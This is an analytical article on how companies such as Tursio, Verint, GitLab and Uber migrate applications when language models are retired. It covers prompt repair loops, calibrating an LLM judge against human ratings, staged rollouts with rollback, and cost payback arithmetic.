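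Answering one question takes 33 model calls on average, with about 6,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens in total. Tursio has more than 100 installations, which handle thousands of questions a day.

Tursio built its product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. In June 2024 OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would retire that model, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. In April 2025 OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4.5-preview, so Tursio moved to GPT-4.1. That model shuts down on 14 January 2027, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna in its place. If Tursio still uses GPT-4.1 through OpenAI, this will be its third migration in about two years.

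### What failed on the newer models

Tursio's engineers had refined their prompts until GPT-4-32k passed every test in their suite. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the tests and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%.

How serious that is depends on what one test covers, which *Prompt Migration* does not specify. If a test covers a whole question, GPT-4.1 would fail about one question in fifty. If it covers a single model call, errors could add up over the 33 calls a question needs. With an independent 2% chance of error in each call, only 51% of questions (0.98^33) would finish without an error. Real results were probably better, because engineers tend to fill test suites with difficult cases.

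Both newer models sometimes left out sorting or grouping, invented columns, or missed a filter that the question only implied. They also misread a column named TIMES_LATE as a time. GPT-4.1 took questions more literally than the old model had. For example, it might not sort the results by date when asked how something had changed "over time". GPT-4.5-preview had all these problems, and it also wrote messages such as "could not find" where the parser expected a list and added sorting that nobody had asked for.

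OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-4.1 had warned customers about part of this. It says the model follows instructions more closely than its predecessors and infers less of what a prompt leaves out.

### Rewriting the prompts

The old prompt for finding filters consisted of three short instructions and some examples. The new one sets an exact output format and adds eight rules, several of which match the observed failures. If there are no filters, the model must return an empty list rather than a "could not find" message. It must also infer columns that the question only implies and copy values from the question as closely as possible. Prompts that were a few lines long grew to about a page.

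Those pages may in turn be too prescriptive for a later model. The examples also need checking, because one in the published prompt is a request for records between January 2018 and August 2009, and the filter listed as the correct answer matches no date. A test that only compared the model's filter with that answer would not catch the mistake.

With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 100% of the tests. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the engineers rewrote the prompts to fix failures in those same tests.

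They also built a separate migration test set of 110 questions, drawn from hundreds of customers' workloads. The easy questions state each operation openly. The moderate ones reword easy questions and include cases that had failed before, and the hard ones leave operations for the model to infer. Tursio now uses the set in a loop:

1. Run the 110 questions on the new model and list the failures.
2. Rewrite the prompts behind those failures, using the provider's prompting guide.
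3. Run the questions again, and repeat until all of them pass.
4. Run the older regression tests. If any fail, extend the migration test set and start again.

The tests can run unattended. Each question takes 33 calls, so one pass through the set takes about 3,600. Engineers have to study the failures and rewrite the prompts. They also had to write the questions, which was slow because it required a good understanding of each customer's data. The set still has too few questions that combine several tables.

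Even a perfect score on 110 questions leaves some doubt. If the new model failed 2% of customers' questions, 110 questions picked at random would all pass about 11% of the time (0.98^110). The loop also feeds regression failures back into the test set, so after a few rounds the engineers have tuned the prompts to every test they have. They could avoid this by setting aside some customer questions and running them only once, just before release.

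### From a couple of months to a couple of weeks

According to *Prompt Migration*, Tursio's first migration took a couple of months from start to finish, and the structured method cuts that to a couple of weeks. The paper makes this claim in one sentence, without dates, hours or the number of people involved. It is unclear whether Tursio had already completed a migration that quickly or only expected to. Both figures appear to be calendar time, so they don't show how much labor the method saves.

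Even if the figures are accurate, the method may not explain all of the time saved. By the later migration, the engineers had experience with this work and already had explicit prompts. GPT-4.5-preview and GPT-4.1 also failed in many of the same ways, so some repairs for one model probably helped with the other. A team repeating a similar job would likely have been faster even without a formal loop. Building the 110 questions also took time, and a company starting from nothing would have to do that work first.

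The direction of the estimate is easy to believe, but the size of the saving rests on one team's recollection.

### Verint's requirements and candidates

Tursio's paper is mostly about repairing prompts for a given model, while Verint's is mostly about choosing the model. Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models and has had to replace each model roughly every 12 months, so it wanted a procedure it could reuse.

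For the question-answering product, the new model had to answer at least as well as Claude 3 Haiku. Verint prefers "I don't know" to a confident wrong answer, but a model that gives that answer too often is no use to contact-centre staff. Answers also had to be concise, use complete sentences and avoid phrases such as "according to my sources". The new model could not be noticeably slower or much more expensive, and it had to be available in the regions where Verint's customers keep their data.

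Before any testing, Verint vetted the possible models for bias, privacy, licensing and hosting cost. Eleven passed, and the tests reduced them to five:

| Check | Removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Did not keep to the XML format |
| Correctness | Nova Micro, Nova Lite, Gemma 3 27B | Not clearly better than the old model |
| Response time | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Too slow |
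| Style | Qwen3-32B with reasoning on (kept with reasoning off) | Style faults in 7.5% of answers, compared with 2.1% with reasoning off |

Qwen3-32B also had trouble with the XML format at first, and the team quickly fixed it by adding examples of correct output to the prompt. Casey and colleagues don't mention trying this with the GPT-OSS models, so a small prompt edit might have kept those models under consideration.

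The team applied a stricter correctness check than its written procedure required. The procedure removes a model if its answers are measurably worse than the old model's, but the team removed models that were not measurably better. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.6 points above the old model on Verint's internal questions (90% interval −4.8 to 6.0) and 3.4 points above it on the public HotpotQA questions (−0.7 to 7.6), so it may well have been an adequate replacement. With small test sets, a model that only equals the old one will usually fail the stricter check, and Casey and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed some models unnecessarily.

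### Scoring thousands of answers

Verint ran the old model and the remaining candidates on 451 questions, with 200 from each of two public sets, HotpotQA and SQuAD, and 51 of its own. Qwen3-32B was tested with reasoning on and off, which brought the total to 11 set-ups and almost 5,000 answers. At about a second per answer, the models could produce them all in under an hour and a half. A person who spent three minutes checking each one would need about six working weeks.

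The team therefore used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to score the answers. It received the question, the source text, a reference answer where there was one, and the answer to be scored, which it marked correct or incorrect. To measure how often these marks were wrong, three assessors rated 146 randomly selected answers. If each assessor spent five minutes on every answer, this took about 37 hours in total.

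The assessors had to decide what counted as "correct" as they went. One question asked how long a bank should take to respond to a report of a problem with a cash withdrawal. The answer mentioned a provisional refund within 10 days but left out the 45-day limit for the investigation. Two assessors called it incomplete, but the team decided it was correct because the question had not directly asked for the limit. After another disagreement, about which benefits a person can claim after redundancy, they agreed that an answer to a question asking for a list is wrong if any item is missing. The scoring model's instructions are more lenient and allow an answer that gives only one of several options. This difference might explain why the model accepted some wrong answers.

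The assessors found too few wrong SQuAD answers to measure the scoring errors, so the team dropped that set. The table compares five scoring methods with the human ratings on Verint's own questions. Three of the methods come from RAGAS, a widely used toolkit for evaluating such systems.

| Scoring method | Correct answers it accepted | Wrong answers it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Verint's method using the full source text | 90% | 38% |
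| Verint's method using only the reference answer | 86% | 50% |
| RAGAS correctness | 76% | 69% |
| RAGAS faithfulness | 88% | 75% |
| RAGAS relevance | 81% | 81% |

RAGAS relevance accepted wrong answers as often as correct ones, so it was useless for choosing a model here. A team relying on it without human ratings might not have noticed.

### The calibration, with a worked example

Verint chose the method that uses the full source text and corrected its scores for the remaining errors. The scoring model accepted 37 of the 40 internal answers that the assessors rated correct and five of the 14 that they rated wrong.

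Let *t* be the share of correct answers that the scoring model accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. With so few ratings, neither share is known precisely, so Verint describes each with a probability distribution:

*t* ~ Beta(37 + 1, 3 + 1)

*f* ~ Beta(5 + 1, 9 + 1)

A beta distribution covers the values from 0 to 1 and becomes narrower as ratings accumulate. The added 1s represent the starting assumption that every value is equally likely. The averages are 38/42 = 0.905 for *t* and 6/16 = 0.375 for *f*.

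Bayes' theorem then converts each mark into a probability that the answer is really correct. Verint assumes that, before scoring, an answer is as likely to be right as wrong:

P(correct, if accepted) = *t* / (*t* + *f*) = 0.905 / 1.280 = 0.707

P(correct, if rejected) = (1 − *t*) / (2 − *t* − *f*) = 0.095 / 0.720 = 0.132

The scoring model accepted 81.9% of Qwen3-32B's answers. The corrected score is therefore

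0.819 × 0.707 + 0.181 × 0.132 = 0.60

Verint's full calculation, which repeats these steps many times, gives 60.8%. Each round draws new values of *t* and *f* from the two distributions and calculates the average difference between the old and new models over all the questions. It then draws one value from a normal distribution around that average, to allow for the limited number of questions. The middle 90% of these final values form the interval. Qwen3-32B scored 9.8 points above Claude 3 Haiku on the internal questions (90% interval 4.2 to 16.2) and 6.4 points above it on HotpotQA (2.7 to 10.3).

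The 60% is a poor estimate of how many answers were correct. The assumption of even odds pulls every score towards one half, although the assessors had rated 40 of 54 answers correct. An alternative is to ask what true share of correct answers, *c*, would lead the scoring model to accept 81.9%:

*c* × 0.905 + (1 − *c*) × 0.375 = 0.819, so *c* = 0.84

For Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, with 73.5% accepted, the same equation gives 68%. That puts it 16 points behind Qwen3-32B, compared with about five in Verint's figures. A company that wants to know how many wrong answers will reach its customers needs this equation, and more human ratings. Because *f* is estimated from only 14 wrong answers, its 90% interval runs from 19% to 58%, and that alone would move Qwen3-32B's 84% to anywhere between 74% and 88%.

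Verint also assumes that the scoring model, Claude Sonnet 4, makes errors at the same rate whichever model wrote the answer. If it favored the style of other Claude models, their scores would be too high. Casey and colleagues consider this risk small because the scoring model can consult a reference answer. They had 54 ratings across 11 set-ups, or about five for each, which is too few to check this assumption well.

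The scoring model, Claude Sonnet 4, will also need replacing, because Anthropic retired it on its own service in June 2026. Verint can run a new scoring model on the same answers and recalculate *t* and *f* using the existing human ratings.

### Prompt versions and the final choice

Verint then tried to improve the prompt for its remaining candidates. The table shows how much each of five rewritten prompts changed Nova 2 Lite's correctness compared with the original, in percentage points with 90% intervals. MIPROv2 is a program that writes and tests new versions of a prompt.

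| Prompt version | Internal questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Key instructions in capitals | +2.6 (−2.0 to 7.6) | +1.7 (−1.1 to 4.6) |
| Capitals and a request for evidence | +2.0 (−2.3 to 6.5) | 0.0 (−2.7 to 2.6) |
| Amazon's prompt optimizer | +2.5 (−1.6 to 7.0) | −3.3 (−6.6 to −0.1) |
| MIPROv2, aiming for word overlap with the reference answer | +8.0 (3.0 to 13.7) | −0.5 (−4.0 to 3.1) |
| MIPROv2, aiming for the scoring model's approval | +6.6 (1.7 to 12.2) | −2.2 (−5.9 to 1.4) |

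Casey and colleagues report no statistically significant improvement, but both MIPROv2 prompts did produce one on the internal questions. Neither helped on HotpotQA, even though the training examples included other HotpotQA questions. Both prompts also raised the share of internal questions that the model answered with "I don't know," from 2.1% to 7.5% and 6.4%. This may be because the team had paired half the training questions with the wrong source text and made "I don't know" the correct answer.

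The final choice depended on more than correctness:

| | Claude 3 Haiku (old) | Qwen3-32B | Nova 2 Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, internal questions | – | +9.8 points | +4.9 points | +12.8 points |
| Correctness, HotpotQA | – | +6.4 points | +4.8 points | +8.2 points |
| "I don't know", internal questions | 11.7% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Median response time, internal questions | 1.06 s | 0.62 s | 0.59 s | 1.10 s |
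| Price tier | Middle | Low | Middle | High |
| Available in four listed regions outside the US | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Can process files | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic recommends as the successor to Claude 3 Haiku, scored highest on correctness. But it was expensive and unavailable in three of the four regions. Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main model and Nova 2 Lite for requests that involve files. The product now depends on two models instead of one, so it will probably face model retirements more often.

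### From baseline to release

The two accounts can be combined, with Tursio's repair loop following Verint's selection. An engineer runs the old prompt on every candidate, then repairs prompts only for those that do reasonably well. This saves a lot of rewriting, although it can eliminate a model that needed only a small fix. The last three steps in the table come mainly from GitLab's *Model Migration Process*, the company's guide for its own engineers. None of the three companies logged hours by step, so the division of work is inferred from their descriptions.

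| Step | Engineers' time | Waiting or review | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the old model's results while it is still available | Choose the test questions | – | Run them |
| 2. Select candidates | Compare price, regions and features | Legal, privacy and licensing checks | – |
| 3. Check settings and output format | Correct requests, add format examples | – | Run sample requests |
| 4. Calibrate the scoring | Rate a sample of answers | Agree on difficult cases | Score the same sample |
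| 5. Compare the candidates | Interpret the results | – | Generate and score all answers |
| 6. Repair prompts and code | Study failures and rewrite | – | Rerun every test |
| 7. Let staff use the new model | Fix reported problems | A week or more of normal use | Collect speed and error figures |
| 8. Release it to customers in stages | Decide whether to continue | Watch each stage | Direct a share of requests to the new model |
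| 9. Finish | Remove old settings, update documents | – | – |

These are the steps that careful teams took, but the two accounts can't show that every step is worth the effort. Tursio and Verint wrote about their own products, and companies whose migrations went badly have less reason to publish. Neither account includes a comparison group, such as a similar product whose engineers changed the model and fixed problems as customers reported them. Casey and colleagues also don't say how long Verint's work took, so the only duration in the two papers is Tursio's rough estimate.

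GitLab plans one to two weeks for a simple update within one provider's models and one to two months for a new provider or a version with breaking changes. A central team adds each new model to the company's own gateway, but the teams responsible for individual features must still test and adjust their prompts and manage the release. GitLab notes that it could technically finish some migrations quickly, but that it usually plans for longer to allow for testing and gradual release.

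### Gradual release and rollback

GitLab controls each release with a feature flag, a switch that turns on new code for selected users. Its *Claude 4.0 Sonnet Duo Workflow Rollout Plan* (2025) shows the stages for one coding agent. Individual employees could use Claude Sonnet 4 from 23 May 2025, and the plan scheduled access for all staff on 5 June and for customers in a private test on 10 June. Before a wider release, the new model had to do at least as well as the old one on 200 bug-fixing tasks, without failing to produce a fix more often. Staff also had to be satisfied after a week of active use, which extra engineering could not have shortened.

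Other features took longer to move to the same model. According to GitLab's *Claude Sonnet 4.0 Upgrade* (2025), the coding agent's flag was fully on by 12 June, followed by code generation on 16 June and several summary features on 18 June. A feature that diagnoses failed software builds moved on 1 July, 39 days after the first employees had access. Two security features were still unfinished in that record, and one was waiting for another team to run quality tests. The team behind automated code review planned to delay its swap to avoid disturbing the feature's launch. A survey respondent at GitLab could therefore have given several honest answers when asked how long this swap took.

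Staff use can reveal problems that a test set misses. GitLab's *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide* mentions request quotas that turn out to be too low and replies that need extra clean-up before users see them. GitLab can keep selected customers on the old model if they cannot switch in time. GitLab's *Claude 4.0 Sonnet Code Generation Rollout Plan* (2025) calls for a pause or rollback if users accept fewer suggestions or replies become slower.

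How long a stage should last depends on traffic. Suppose a new model causes a failure in 1% of requests. An application needs about 300 requests for a 95% chance that the failure occurs at least once (1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95), and someone still has to recognize it. If the kitchenware shop sends a tenth of its 400 daily refund requests to the new model, reaching 300 takes seven or eight days. Verint, with 5.3 million chats a month, would get there in about four hours by sending 1% of its traffic.

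AWS's *continuous deployment* also describes a shadow deployment, in which the new model runs alongside the existing one. The shop could send every refund request to both models for a few days but act only on the old model's decisions. Its engineers would have to disable the payment tool for the new model, or some customers might receive two refunds.

Turning off a flag returns users to the old model, though not always at once. GitLab's *[FF] use_vertex_codestral_code_completion*, a plan for moving one model to a different host, raises the share of users on the new host in steps at least 15 minutes apart. A rollback would take effect immediately for requests that pass through GitLab's servers, but could take about an hour for code editors that connect directly, because they keep their existing access until it expires.

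Rollback is possible only until the old model is retired. Claude 3 Haiku's retirement date was 20 April 2026 on Anthropic's own service and 13 November on Amazon's Bedrock in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. After the old model's retirement date, the shop's only quick fallback might be to send every refund request to staff.

GitLab therefore aims to finish two to four weeks before a provider's cutoff. With 60 days' notice, that can leave as little as 32 days for the migration, so one that takes one to two months may have to start before the provider announces the retirement.

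## What engineers at large companies say about preparing for a swap

Marshall published the survey results with remarks from engineers and executives who deal with model changes at work. Uber had already published *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) in August, which explains how the company chooses models for the agents that help write its software.

| Company | Speaker | Occasion in 2026 |
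|---|---|---|
| PayPal | Ren Zhang, vice president and global head of AI product | VentureBeat event, 8 October; statement through a spokesperson, 10 November |
| Box | Ben Kus, chief technology officer | VentureBeat podcast interview, 30 October |
| Upwork | Sudhanshu Bist, vice president of platform infrastructure engineering | VentureBeat summit, 28 October; email, 11 November |
| Adobe | Anjul Bhambhri, senior vice president of engineering | VentureBeat summit, 28 October |
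| Tetrate | Varun Talwar, co-founder and chief technology officer | VentureBeat summit, 28 October |
| Uber | Uday Kiran Medisetty, distinguished engineer | Company blog, 27 August |

These accounts come from conference talks and company blogs, where people rarely describe their worst migrations, and they contain more advice than measurement. Some of the speakers also work for companies that sell what they recommend.

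### Less fine-tuning

PayPal has had to change the model in an application "many times", according to Zhang. In one case, it moved its commerce agent, which helps shoppers research and buy products, to a smaller, faster model. Fine-tuning improved that model's accuracy, but not enough. PayPal made the change during internal testing, before the agent reached customers, so it would not count as a swap in VentureBeat's survey.

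PayPal later decided to fine-tune less because, Zhang said, the work takes a specialist team and "you have to now fine-tune again" with each new model. The company still does some fine-tuning, and weighs it against using models unmodified.

There is good evidence that fine-tuning makes a swap harder. In Kim's study of open-source projects, the few applications with fine-tuned models needed the largest edits. But this doesn't show that a company can fine-tune less and keep the same accuracy. Bist told Marshall that Upwork still uses small, tuned models for routine tasks with clear limits, such as matching freelancers to jobs. Fine-tuning may suit such work better because the task changes little from year to year.

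Neither PayPal nor Upwork is selling anything with this advice. A company that does fine-tune can at least keep its training examples. If the kitchenware shop stored its staff's past refund decisions in a plain format, it could train a replacement model on them without relabeling the cases.

### Tests that are ready before the new model

Uber's account gives the most detail on testing. For each agent, engineers first build a benchmark from the agent's real work. They run the agent in a harness that can use any model, and move it to the model with the best balance of cost, quality and reliability. Medisetty advises teams to "keep moving" because the best choice "shifts every few weeks".

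One of these agents, uReview, checks every code change that Uber's engineers propose. Its benchmark consists of real code changes with known bugs, which the team graded as easy, medium or hard. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the agent's warnings that point to real bugs) with recall (the share of the known bugs that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

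If a model gives 50 warnings, 40 of them correct, on code with 80 known bugs, its precision is 80%, its recall is 50%, and its F1 is 62%. A model could find more bugs by flagging almost everything, but its precision would fall and lower its F1. Uber also records the cost of each review, the response time and the number of timeouts.

The team compared ten configurations this way. Medisetty reports that switching models improved the F1 and greatly reduced the cost per review, but does not say how long the switch took or how much of the harness had to change. Uber's account supports the claim that good tests help a company choose a better model. The main evidence that they also shorten the swap is still Tursio's recollection that its structured method cut the time from a couple of months to a couple of weeks.

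Even Uber's teams used to release agents before setting up evaluation, which they then had to add while fixing problems, according to ZenML's *Building an Evaluation-First Culture for Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026). Uber's platform team responded by recording agents' steps automatically and sending developers a starter set of tests written by an AI model. ZenML has an interest in promoting these practices because it sells tools for building and running AI systems, while Uber gains little from doing so.

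Box tests models and harnesses together. Kus said engineers tailor their software to one model, and then "a new model just maybe acts differently". He added that newer models often don't give better results, though executives often assume they will. He expects companies to see "the most severely different results based on the harness", because the leading models are all very good.

The harness experiments support testing models and harnesses in pairs, since the same DeepSeek update brought a clear gain in only one of three harnesses. They give weaker support to Kus's ranking. Liu and Han found that changing the harness altered no more results on their hardest tasks than repeating a run did, and in Runta's data the model explained far more of the cost than the harness did. However, Runta's models differed widely in price, and Kus was comparing only the leading models.

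Testing many pairs of models and harnesses is cheap if the scoring is automatic. Suppose each of the refund assistant's 400 test cases uses 9,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, one run costs about $45, so testing five models in four harnesses would cost about $900 even if every model were that expensive. A week of an engineer's time would probably cost more.

### Who approves the change

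Automatic tests would save the most time if a company released the new model as soon as it passed them. VentureBeat's survey on agent reliability suggests that companies became less willing to do this. The share of respondents whose organizations allowed some production changes based on automated evaluation alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August.

Those percentages leave out organizations that deploy no autonomous agents. In August, 16% of the 140 respondents worked at such organizations, so the 56% is a share of about 118 people. Plumb reports that 32% of them already skipped review for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were building towards it. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

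Even if the 118 respondents were a random sample, the 56% figure would have a margin of error of about nine points. The two waves also surveyed different people, so companies' attitudes could have changed by much less than 19 points. Even without that comparison, the August figures are informative, because only about a third of these respondents said their organization already skipped human review for any production change.

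The question covered production changes in general, and some respondents may have been thinking of agents that write and release code. But a new model can change every answer an application gives, so a company that wants a person to approve small code changes is unlikely to deploy a new model based on a test score alone.

This limits how much an evaluation set can speed up a swap. Suppose testing takes the kitchenware shop ten days, and the change then waits for a review meeting held every two weeks. The wait averages seven days, for a total of 17. If better tests cut the ten days to one, the total falls only to eight days, about half the original delay.

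Companies have a reason to keep the review, since most respondents whose organizations test before release had seen a feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers. A reviewer who sees only the average score would probably miss the same failures. She would learn more from the cases where the old and new models disagree, such as the 25 refund requests that only the old model got right.

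Respondents do not seem to be giving up on automatic tests. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the two waves, although VentureBeat's figures for individual vendors have been unstable. When asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 30% chose human review and 21% chose automated evaluation.

### Gateways and automatic choice

Talwar said at the summit that some of Tetrate's customers no longer care which model answers a request and tell the company to "put whatever string you want" in the model setting. He also said that Tetrate was not yet "fully there" in knowing which model is right for which task. Tetrate sells the automatic mode, so his admission is more credible than his account of satisfied customers.

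Larger companies often run their own gateways. VentureBeat's *Agentic Infrastructure Stack Summit* (2026), the program for the October event, describes a platform that PayPal is building for all its agents, with a gateway for controls and support for several agent frameworks. At Uber, more than 800 internal projects send over 100 million model requests a day through one gateway, according to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of Medisetty's conference talk.

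Uber's gateway also helps with testing. Its logs and records of agents' work feed the company's benchmarks, so engineers can build test cases from employees' actual requests. This may be more useful in a swap than being able to change the model in one line. A shop without such records would have to reconstruct old refund requests from emails and order histories before it could compare two models.

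There is little evidence that a gateway alone shortens a swap. In Kim's study, projects that already had an abstraction layer did not make smaller edits or migrate earlier, and VentureBeat did not ask about gateways.

Box's *Change* (2026), a chapter of its report on AI in large companies, gives similar but broader advice, recommending that companies run several models and keep "every part swappable". Box sells software for managing and searching company documents, so it would benefit if customers treated models as replaceable and kept their documents with Box. The chapter also describes a growing trend towards using several suppliers, citing 2.3 "model providers" per respondent in 2025 and about 3.3 "AI tools" in 2026. These figures are not directly comparable, because a company can use several tools that run on one provider's models.

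### Smaller models for narrow tasks

Adobe's marketing agent, CX Coworker, uses a cheaper model to select the context for a larger one. According to the summit program, Bhambhri argues that selecting context narrowly lowers token costs and improves results. Adobe sells Coworker, and neither the program nor Marshall's article gives figures for the improvement.

Uber does something similar with subagents, which a main agent starts to handle part of a task. Subagents run on a weaker, cheaper model unless an engineer chooses otherwise, because their tasks are well defined and seldom need the best reasoning. Medisetty calls this the more effective of Uber's two default settings for controlling which models its engineers' sessions run on.

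Uber's AI spending fits this account. Its chief technology officer said in April that the company had already used up its 2026 AI budget. Weekly agent requests have grown 9.4 times since February, but total AI spending has been stable since April, according to Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026). These figures come from Uber, and they don't show how much the cheaper models contributed, because Uber introduced several other savings in the same months.

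It is less clear whether dividing the work makes the next swap easier. Each model has a narrower job, which engineers can test separately. In the refund assistant, they could check whether a cheap model picks the right passages from the refund rules before looking at any decisions. But the shop would depend on two models, and each would eventually need replacing. If the cheap model's replacement picked different passages, the larger model's decisions could change even though nobody had changed that model.

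### When a price cut pays for a swap

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's price as 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens, down from 10 and 50 dollars for Fable 5.1. Both prices fell by 20%, so a company that uses the same number of tokens with the new model saves 20% whatever its mix of input and output. It can compare that saving with the cost of the swap. Cached input, which the provider stores for reuse, has a separate price and may change the total.

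If *B* is the monthly bill and *L* is the cost of the labor, the swap pays for itself after

*L* / (0.20 × *B*) months

On an assumed bill of $10,000 a month, the swap saves $2,000 a month. If it takes three weeks of an engineer's time at an assumed $4,000 a week, the labor costs $12,000, and the savings cover that in six months.

The refund assistant is much smaller, with 400 cases a day, or 12,000 in a 30-day month. Each case uses 9,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. On Fable 5.1 this costs $1,680 a month, $1,080 for input and $600 for output. Moving to Fable 5.2 would save $336 a month.

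| Monthly bill before the swap | Monthly saving | Payback with one week of labor ($4,000) | Payback with three weeks ($12,000) | Payback with nine weeks ($36,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,680 (refund assistant) | $336 | 12 months | 36 months | 107 months |
| $10,000 | $2,000 | 2 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| $50,000 | $10,000 | 2 weeks | 5 weeks | 4 months |

The kitchenware shop would need a year to recoup the cost of even one week of work, and Anthropic has promised to keep Fable 5.2 available only until 9 November 2027. A company that spends $50,000 a month on one application has good reason to act quickly. The table also shows why it matters whether VentureBeat's respondents meant weeks of labor or calendar weeks. A swap that takes four calendar weeks but only four days of labor would cost about $3,200, which the company with the $10,000 bill would recoup in less than two months.

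The move from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 may well take less than three weeks of work, because Anthropic calls it "mostly drop-in". But the calculated saving depends on the new model using as many tokens as the old one. If it used 25% more, the saving would disappear (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The saving also depends on the swap succeeding. If there is a one-in-four chance that the company returns to the old model, the expected saving in the $10,000 example falls to $1,500 a month and the swap takes eight months to pay for itself.

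A better model can also reduce staff costs. If Fable 5.2 settled enough disputed refunds to save the shop's staff two hours a day, at $30 an hour, the shop would save $1,800 a month, more than its entire model bill. So the shop's engineers should measure how many cases staff have to review under each model before choosing one based on the price per token.

New releases make a swap harder to time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June at 10 and 50 dollars. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September at the same base price, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and Fable 5.2 came ten weeks later. A three-week swap would pay for itself in ten weeks only if the model bill were about $26,000 a month or more.

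A company can keep the saving after a new release by staying on Fable 5.2, but it might spend less by skipping that version. Suppose the company with the $10,000 bill expects to adopt the next release anyway, and moving straight to it from Fable 5.1 would take the same three weeks. If the next release came after another ten weeks, skipping Fable 5.2 would lose about $4,600 in savings but avoid $12,000 of labor. Skipping is cheaper if the next release arrives within six months, so a company would need a reason beyond the 20% saving to move to every new version.

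The better offer may also come from a different range of models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Claude Opus 5, released after Fable 5, as cheaper to run and better at many tasks. A company that had just spent three weeks moving an application to Fable 5 might have had to consider another swap long before the benefits of the first outweighed the work it took.

### Staying with the old model

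Given these numbers, Bist's preference for keeping the existing model in production makes sense for many applications. The refund assistant costs less per month than half a week of an engineer's time. If it works well, there is little to gain from switching to a cheaper model, and the switch could introduce failures in cases that staff have stopped checking.

Companies can also cut costs without changing the model. To measure its savings, Uber held one model fixed from February to July, because "behavior shifts with every upgrade and model family". The cost per 1,000 requests on that model fell by almost 34% from its peak, more than the Fable 5.2 price cut. Measuring from the peak makes the drop look larger, and some of it could have occurred because people asked the agents to do different things. But several of Uber's measures would reduce almost any bill. Uber set reasoning to medium by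 default, shortened long conversations before they reached the model's limit, and kept repeated text in the provider's cache for an hour instead of five minutes.

The shop could use caching too. Suppose 5,000 of the 9,000 input tokens in each refund case are instructions and tool descriptions that never change. They cost $600 a month on Fable 5.1. At the rate Medisetty gives for cached text, a tenth of the normal input price, they would cost $60 plus a storage charge. Caching would therefore save up to $540 a month, compared with $336 from the swap. Engineers would have to set up the cache, but they would not need to test 400 refund decisions again because the model's behavior would stay the same.

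No company in these accounts sells the advice to leave a model alone, but the advice works only until the provider retires the model. VKTR, an online magazine about AI at work, warns that providers retire widely used models on their own schedules, whether or not their customers are ready. It also lists costs not counted in engineers' hours, such as retraining staff and revising procedures. According to Kapture CX's *Why Enterprises Are Quietly Building Multi-Model AI Stacks*, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 stopped working in June 2026 after two months' notice. Kapture CX, which sells customer-service software, uses the episode to argue for relying on several models.

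A company can prepare for a model's retirement without swapping at every release. Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli, wrote that the company continuously evaluates new models and uses the best one for each purpose. The shop could copy just the evaluation, running its 400 test cases on each important new model, at about $45 a time, and keeping the results. When the provider announced a retirement date, the engineers would already know which replacements came close and which cases they had to fix.
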